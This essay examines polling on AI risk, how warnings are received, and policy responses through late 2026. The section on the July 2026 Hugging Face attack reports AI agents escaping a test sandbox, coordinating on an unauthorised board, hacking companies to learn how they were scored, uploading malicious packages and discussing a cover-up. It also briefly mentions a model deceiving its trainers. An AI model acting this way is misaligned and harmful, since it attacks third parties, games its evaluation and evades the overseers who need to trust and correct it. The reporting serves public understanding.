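CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, just over a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. Respondents preferred slowing AI down to stopping it altogether, which very few wanted. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and a government may have to choose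 between that and slowing down.

### Whether September changed anyone's mind

Most Americans were already worried about AI before September. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63 per cent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, and that 8 in 10 favoured careful development over rapid progress. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 60 per cent of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share was holding steady.

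In August 2025, 71 per cent of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos they were worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Liberal.gr's *Οι Αμερικανοί φοβούνται ότι η AI θα αφανίσει μόνιμα θέσεις εργασίας*. In October 2026, 65 per cent saw a high risk of job losses. These figures do not show whether concern fell, because the questions were different and a person can worry about a risk without calling it high.

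Gallup does repeat a question about work. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. This is good evidence of growing concern, but Saad published it a week after Coxon's posts, too soon to reveal much about the posts' effect.

### How many people rank AI as urgent

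Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts their open-ended answers into categories. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 31 per cent named an economic problem and 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership. Only 1 per cent gave an answer in "advancement of computers/technology", the category where most answers about AI would presumably go. The share was also 1 per cent in August, and earlier figures from Gallup (2026) show that it had not exceeded 1 per cent since the previous November.

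The September interviews began a week before Coxon resigned, so they are a weak test of whether he made AI more salient. They are a better test of the effect of the summer's incidents with AI agents, which had been in the news since July and had barely changed the figure.

Gallup's category probably misses some people worried about AI. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI may answer "unemployment", and someone who blames data centres for a higher electricity bill may answer "the cost of living". But only 1 per cent named unemployment in September, so even counting all of them as worried about AI would not make it a leading concern.

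Respondents rate AI as more important when the pollster mentions it. Vanguard's *Five issues shaping the vote* (2026) reports that AI regulation was among the most important factors in a September Emerson College poll that asked about particular issues. When the Pew Research Center let people answer freely in October, government ethics came second to the economy with just 9 per cent, so AI can't have scored higher than that.

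In an Associated Press survey of roughly 100,000 voters in the November midterm elections, about 6 in 10 said AI would do more to hurt society, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). About 9 in 10 called the cost of living a "crucial" or "major" factor. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues.

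Voters can call several issues crucial but can rank only one first, so even the economy loses support when they have to choose. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, found that 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote, about twice the share who later ranked it first. Sound polls can therefore support both a campaigner's claim that most voters fear AI and a party strategist's claim that almost nobody votes on it.

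One reason for the gap may be that few Americans thought either party handled AI better than the other, as the Los Angeles Times reports. A worried voter who sees no difference between the candidates on AI has to choose between them for other reasons.

Data centres may be different, because people can see them and local politicians can block them. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community. That opposition could slow AI development even if it comes entirely from people worried about noise, water or electricity prices rather than extinction.

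### What a single survey can show

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, and only 12.4 per cent used survey experiments, in which researchers vary what people read or hear and compare their answers. Artificial general intelligence, the subject of many of the most serious warnings, was almost absent from the empirical studies.

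A single survey can estimate how many people would give a certain answer that week, but not whether a warning caused the answer, whether people will still give it next month, or whether they will act on it. Some may not have had an opinion until the interviewer asked. The American political scientist Philip Converse used interviews with the same people over four years in the 1950s and found that many changed their answers to policy questions almost at random. He concluded in 1964 that they had no real opinion on those questions. People have heard far more about AI than about the obscure policies in some of his questions, but few have had reason to think about how a government would slow it down.

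### Which messages mobilise people

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which warnings would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey covered 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

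The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Respondents saw each message about three times on average. This method makes respondents choose between messages, whereas someone rating them separately might call all of them important.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, and existential risk came last. The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

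Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

The ranking has other limits. Because one message had to lose every time another won, some theme was bound to come last, even if all 18 messages would have made people more willing to act. The survey had no comparison group that read nothing, and it didn't require anyone to take an action such as signing a petition. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One unpopular sentence about a chatbot therapist pulled down the mental health theme, which would otherwise have had an average score. A badly written sentence about extinction could have pulled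 down the extinction theme in the same way.

Even jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position, and they rarely connected the problem with politics. Messages about children scored more consistently across different wordings.

The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They want governments to reduce catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want a poor result for existential risk. But organisations that design public campaigns benefit from the conclusion that such campaigns are necessary.

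Some campaigners hope that anger about present harms will lead to rules that also reduce the larger dangers. If a government responds to suicides linked to chatbots by requiring safety tests before release and independent audits, it could later apply the same rules to more dangerous systems. These campaigners concede that the government might only set an age limit for chatbots. In that case, they would have mobilised the public without reducing the risk that worried them most.

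### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics object to extinction warnings because they think that people can worry about only so much, and that those who worry about a machine takeover will worry less about biased software or fake videos.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They published their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various harms.

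Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, and it doesn't contradict the message test. Reading about extinction can make a person more concerned about it even if a message about jobs would be more likely to make that person sign a petition. But Hoes and Gilardi measured attitudes shortly after people read a few headlines. Months of coverage could have a different effect, and so could competition for the limited time of ministers and parliaments.

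### The charge of hype and self-interest

Other critics say extinction warnings make AI products sound more powerful than they are. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise a utopia and people who predict an apocalypse both wrongly treat programs that produce plausible text as if they were on the way to becoming all-powerful minds. If they are right, a company's warning that its next model could end the world also promotes that model by exaggerating its power.

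Philip Ball calls the predictions of apocalypse a "distraction" from AI's real problems. Gary Marcus has also complained about the attention given to the end of the world, but he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and has long argued that current systems are dangerous because they are unreliable. When he testified to the US Senate that May, though, he warned that badly designed regulation could burden small companies so heavily that only the largest survived. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. Andrew Ng went further that October and accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, openly available AI models.

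Much of the public also suspects the companies' motives. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll in which large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power and replace human workers. When a company warns about its own product, its audience is therefore inclined to look for a hidden motive.

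The usual reply is that many of the people who give these warnings have no stake in AI companies or gave one up. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon left their companies, and the last two were willing to lose valuable shares, although people can also gain from leaving.

These examples show that self-interest can't explain every warning, but it might still explain those from company leaders. Looking at how those leaders behave would help to find out.

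| What to observe | Expected if leaders warn mainly to promote their companies | Expected if they mainly believe what they say |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with no stake | Much less worried than company leaders | Often worried too |
| Private messages | Calmer than public statements | As worried as public statements, or more |
| Proposed rules | Support for those that hurt rivals more | Support for some that hurt their own company more |
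| Timing | More warnings before share sales and product launches | More warnings after new evidence of danger |

The evidence suggests that the warnings are sincere. Many of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys saw a serious chance of extinction or a similar disaster, and most of them worked outside the leading companies. The companies may have influenced their opinions, but few respondents stood to profit directly from holding them.

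Private messages are rarer, but one became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. The email is hard to read as advertising, since there was nothing to sell to the public. But it was still meant to persuade, because Altman hoped for Musk's support and knew that Musk feared AI.

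In June 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024, the company opposed California's SB 1047. These efforts count against the theory that OpenAI wanted strict rules to shut out rivals. They fit better with the suspicion that company leaders call for regulation in general but fight rules that would bind them. The leaders may also have thought these particular rules were bad.

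Nobody appears to have systematically studied when company leaders issue public warnings about AI. A researcher could date every such warning over ten years and check whether the warnings cluster before funding rounds or after incidents. Comparing those leaders with former colleagues who have sold their shares would also help.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a selfish motive. Motive matters most to people who can't check a claim themselves and have to decide whom to trust, and that includes nearly everyone who reads about superintelligence.

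### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that the villagers ignore him when a wolf comes. Disaster researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have tested it most thoroughly on American tornado warnings. The National Weather Service issues these warnings often, and everyone can soon see whether a tornado came.

The false-alarm ratio is the share of tornado warnings that are not followed by a tornado. If forecasters issue 100 warnings and tornadoes follow 25 of them, the ratio is 75 per cent, which is close to the national average. At that rate, hardly anyone would still take shelter if the cry-wolf effect were as strong as in the fable.

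Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared tornado deaths and injuries in places with different false-alarm ratios. After allowing for factors such as storm strength, they found that a typical increase in the ratio (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. Their study has the advantage of measuring real harm, but they couldn't observe whether the victims had heard and ignored the warnings. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways they didn't measure.

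JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with their counties' records. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they would take shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual one. People who believed there were more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to say they would protect themselves. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do during a warning, so this study is weaker evidence about behaviour than the casualty figures, but better evidence about what people know.

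In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect in the laboratory. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer that sometimes raised false alarms. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when it included the probability of frost.

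False alarms seem to do some damage, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. People may tolerate false tornado warnings because sheltering for half an hour is a small inconvenience and they have seen what a tornado can do.

AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in two ways. Slowing AI development could cost companies and their customers a great deal, which gives them a reason to remember failed predictions, and nobody has seen the disaster that the gravest warnings describe. But AI warnings come from many people who predict different things, so the public has no single track record to follow. If even residents of tornado country don't know how often tornado warnings are wrong, most people probably aren't counting failed AI forecasts. Journalists, officials and professional critics are more likely to count them, and could pass their distrust on to others.

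### AI forecasts that failed and forecasts that events overtook

Some warnings about AI have not come true. In November 2014 Musk wrote, in a comment he soon deleted, that something seriously dangerous could happen with AI within five years, or ten at most. Nothing that clearly fits his description happened in those ten years. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, but later and far better models did make machine-written spam common.

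Some failed AI forecasts were promises rather than warnings. In 1965 the American AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His mistake is a good reason to distrust confident dates for powerful AI, including those in many warnings, but it doesn't show that people who warn of danger are less reliable than people who promise benefits.

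Other forecasts greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go, but it took nineteen. In 2021 forecasters hired by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI system to solve about 13 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, and it solved 50 per cent. People who dismissed warnings because such abilities were decades away were wrong about the timing. That didn't prove the warnings right, because a machine can be good at mathematics without being dangerous. The incidents with AI agents in 2026 were closer to what the warnings had predicted, though still far short of extinction.

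How much trust people should lose when a disaster they warned of doesn't happen depends on how likely they said it was. Suppose an official thinks two advisers are equally likely to be right. One gives a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster by a certain date, and the other says the chance is practically zero. The first adviser therefore gives a 90 per cent chance that the date will pass safely, and the second nearly 100 per cent. If it does pass safely, the official should lower the chance that the first adviser was right from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47 per cent. If the first adviser had given a 90 per cent chance of disaster, the figure would fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9 per cent.

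Nobody would survive to record a correct warning of extinction, so every audience will find that all such warnings so far have failed, whether the danger was large or small. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are more informative, because people would have been around to notice if those predictions had come true.

If people are still alive in January 2031, that will be strong evidence against Coxon's warning about 2030 if he meant a near certainty, but only weak evidence if he meant a small chance. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment suggests that people who give such warnings would keep more trust if they stated the probability, as Evan Hubinger did, and journalists also reported any conditions attached to it.

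## What policymakers do with the warnings they hear

Governments sometimes act on dangers that few voters think about, as Congress did with asteroids, and they can fail to act on dangers that worry most voters. The low priority the public gives AI therefore explains only part of how officials have responded to the warnings.

### How an issue gets onto the agenda

In the late 1970s the American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington to find out why governments take up some issues and leave others alone for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a bad condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and criticise each other's. The political stream consists of elections, the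 national mood and pressure from organised groups. A major decision becomes likely when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window and found that it usually closes quickly, so people who start drafting a proposal after it opens are often too late.

A focusing event, such as a disaster, can suddenly make officials recognise a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines such events as sudden, rare, at least potentially harmful, and known to the public and officials at about the same time. Congress had failed for about fifteen years to agree on an oil spill liability law when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed one in August 1990, using existing proposals. The ozone hole had a similar effect on the treaty on CFCs.

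A focusing event doesn't determine what governments do next. Supporters of the US National Science Foundation had asked for $33.5 million a year, but Congress gave it $3.5 million for its first full year. Americans already knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear bombs and had tested a long-range missile, but few were alarmed until it launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The United States responded by speeding up its research. Within a year Congress had passed a large education act, and by 1959 the foundation's budget was three times its level before Sputnik. An alarming AI incident could persuade a government to restrain its companies or to race harder.

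### Unheard, doubted or outranked

Officials can fail to act on a warning for the same three reasons as the public: they haven't heard it, they doubt it, or they accept it but rank other aims higher. Better evidence may persuade officials who doubt the warning, but those who already believe it are likely to act only if they are offered a precaution that interferes less with their other aims or if political pressure increases.

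People who brief legislators say that many have never heard the warning properly. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a British campaign group, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She judged that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The head of a French think tank on AI safety estimated in mid-2026 that at least a third of the policymakers he had met in international forums fell below the lowest level on his scale of awareness. He also counted 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, up from a handful in early 2023.

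Both authors run or work for organisations that exist to brief officials, so they benefit if donors believe that officials are ignorant. The French author admits this conflict of interest. Both also did their own grading of the officials, and a legislator who has never mentioned loss of control in public may know the argument and think it silly. Still, legislators deal with dozens of subjects, and it is easy to believe that many had heard little about this one before 2026.

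Sometimes the people giving the warning leave out the main point. The same author describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. The submission named no specific risks because its drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one would stop reading. His think tank declined to sign it and sent a separate text that named the risks.

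He saw the second kind of failure in ministers' offices after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, in spring 2026. Officials accepted that it made cyberattacks more likely but asked whether the rest was "just hype". This doubt can persist through repeated briefings, particularly if officials suspect the company is advertising.

By the autumn of 2026, ignorance could no longer explain the decisions of senior American officials. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met the heads of the AI companies in late September. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market. Those aims compete with acting on the warnings, although he may also doubt the warnings themselves.

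### From Bletchley to Paris

The first international summit on AI safety met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain set up an institute to test advanced models. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

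The tone had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign even a mild closing statement, and France used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

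What Kingdon calls the political stream had changed in those fifteen months. Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and European governments feared falling behind. The evidence of danger had not weakened. Just before Paris, an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published a long report on AI's risks.

### A veto and a second attempt in California

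California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom's veto message does not fit any of the three failures, because he accepted the warning but rejected the bill's remedy. He agreed with the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous, and that a rule based on size and cost might give the public a false sense of security. This may have been a polite excuse, given how many large AI companies are in California. But he then asked a group of experts for advice and, exactly a year after the veto, signed SB 53,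 also by Wiener, which is some evidence that he meant what he said.

SB 53 requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protect some employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but the law creates no new liability for the disasters themselves. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and Illinois has since adopted its own.

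### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and these were meant to stay inside a closed test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

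The scale became clear on 26 August, when METR published an investigation that OpenAI had invited. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and The Nation reports that they also discussed how to cover it up. METR thought the attack's purpose was mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, so this was close to Norbert Wiener's fear, in 1960, of machines that pursue a purpose their owners have specified badly.

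Later disclosures revealed that Anthropic's agents had hacked four companies and Meta's had hacked one. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a store of code that programmers across the industry use. The researchers who found that intrusion said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Many critics of the industry dismissed the reports as advertising. *The Nation* replied that outside investigators had exposed many of the incidents, and that the incidents made the companies look incompetent.

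The attack only partly fits Birkland's definition. It was sudden, unusual and harmful, but the public learned of it in stages over six weeks, and no one was hurt. The campaigner Holly Elmore argues that an incident changes minds only if people already believe such an event would signal danger, can recognise it quickly and see an obvious next step. Researchers used to say that catching an AI deceiving its trainers would be a reason to shut everything down. In late 2024, Anthropic published an experiment in which a model did something similar, and within days experts were arguing about whether it counted. The Hugging Face attack was easier to recognise, but the next step was not obvious. Someone who fears an AI takeover would want to slow development, while a security engineer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI needed a better-sealed test environment.

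### The companies ask for limits

Demands on Washington grew much louder after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. The next day OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed controlling. *The Nation* points out that most of Amodei's proposals were voluntary and that his references to government regulation were vague.

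On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would go much further than either man's company had asked, Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. The House version defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a measure of computing power, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. People who recklessly break some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill,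 but considers it unlikely to pass.

Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name his administration now uses for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes commitments to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

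Company leaders had spent weeks asking for some form of oversight, and the president responded by leaving it to the companies. This was still more than the federal government had obtained before, because an outside auditor may find problems that a company would rather not mention, but companies can legally ignore the auditor.

### What followed the accord

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days to report, until 1 February 2027.

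Clayton soon sounded less relaxed than the president. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering requiring companies to report incidents. Clayton cited Anthropic agents that had sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during testing. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, with a different emphasis. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the department's memorandum, which aims to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" while prosecuting criminals and foreign states that misuse AI.

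The November elections changed the political stream again. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two issues, and AI still ranked low when voters had to choose, so the poll does not prove a mandate to prevent extinction. The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that the president's party usually loses such elections and that voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran.

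More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it will also help Congress respond when an AI system malfunctions. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills waiting for the new Congress, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill would require companies to be able to switch their systems off. In early December, legislators still disagreed about which ideas to put in a final law and whether it should override state laws. Congress has moved faster on electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centres.

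Even a united Democratic Party could not pass a safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

The accord now has deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance, also by 31 January.

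| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Binding, revoked January 2025 |
| Bletchley declaration | November 2023 | Voluntary |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024, applying in stages | Binding |
| California's SB 1047 | September 2024 | Would have been binding, vetoed |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Voluntary, not signed by the US or Britain |
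| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | Binding |
| Illinois frontier safety law | 2026 | Binding |
| Federal scheme for checking models before release | June 2026 | Voluntary |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Sanders-Casar ban and FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Would be binding, not passed |

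Most of the binding rules in the table come from US states and the European Union. The US federal government, which has the most power over the leading companies, has relied on voluntary measures since January 2025.

### Rivalry with China and the value of growth

Officials who oppose slowing AI development most often say that China would overtake the United States. Whether this is a good reason depends on what a slowdown would achieve. Suppose a pause would raise the chance that China takes the lead by 20 percentage points, and an AI catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing the lead. The pause would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 points. An American pause might not reduce the risk at all if Chinese companies carried on and could cause the same catastrophe. If both countries paused, the risk might drop a great deal and neither would fall behind.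 The argument is therefore strong against a pause by one country, but much weaker against an agreement between the two or a rule that barely slows anyone, such as a duty to report incidents.

The administration's conduct suggests that beating China is not its only aim. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell its advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. A government that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to sell its rival equipment that could help it catch up, though supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology.

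Share prices also matter to politicians. Any president would worry about a safety rule that might sharply reduce the market value of a company as large as Nvidia.

### Lobbying

AI companies have sharply increased their spending on lobbying. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that lobbyists earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, 36 per cent more than a year earlier. Six large companies employed 307 lobbyists that quarter, according to Fortune (2026), more than one for every two members of Congress.

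Lobbying spending rose again after the Hugging Face attack. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, puts Meta's spending from July to September at $5.9 million. Filings by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI for the same months add up to $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the three companies' total at $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap between the two totals to differences in how companies account for lobbying.

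The advocacy group Public Citizen claims in *Generative Influence* that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. The totals can't show that, because companies hire more lobbyists when new laws look likely, and spending would rise even if lobbying achieved nothing. Some lobbying may also favour regulation. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards and export controls among the subjects Anthropic discussed with officials. The approval of chip sales after Huang's campaign is better evidence of influence, because one can compare what he asked for with what he got.

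### Campaign money

Campaign spending was more evenly matched than lobbying. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives figures for the two networks of political committees that spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Backers | Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other investors |
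| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
| Supported candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his June primary for Congress even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. The defeat could still frighten other politicians, who may not want $8 million of advertising against them. But it also angered many people at OpenAI, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after employees protested.

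The networks' success rates are a poor measure of their power, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found shortly before the election that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. The candidates who received money also did not always agree with the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida after supporting state AI rules that its donors opposed.

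Spending money may be more effective for blocking laws than for passing them. A supporter of regulation has to win in the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto, while an opponent only has to win at one of those stages. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point when he reminded the group's rivals of the 60-vote requirement.

### The case for having waited

An informed, honest and careful official could still have declined to act in 2024. Experts gave very different estimates of the danger, and most survey respondents had never explained how extinction would happen. No AI system had yet done anything like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had raised a false alarm about GPT-2, and since the 1960s people had been predicting thinking machines within twenty years.

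She could also have believed the warning and doubted that any law would help. A precaution is harder to justify when it prevents less of the loss, and nobody could show how much of the danger SB 1047 would remove. Newsom's complaint about the bill's $100 million cost threshold soon looked perceptive. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model and put the cost of its final training run at under $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, but it suggests how quickly the threshold could have become outdated.

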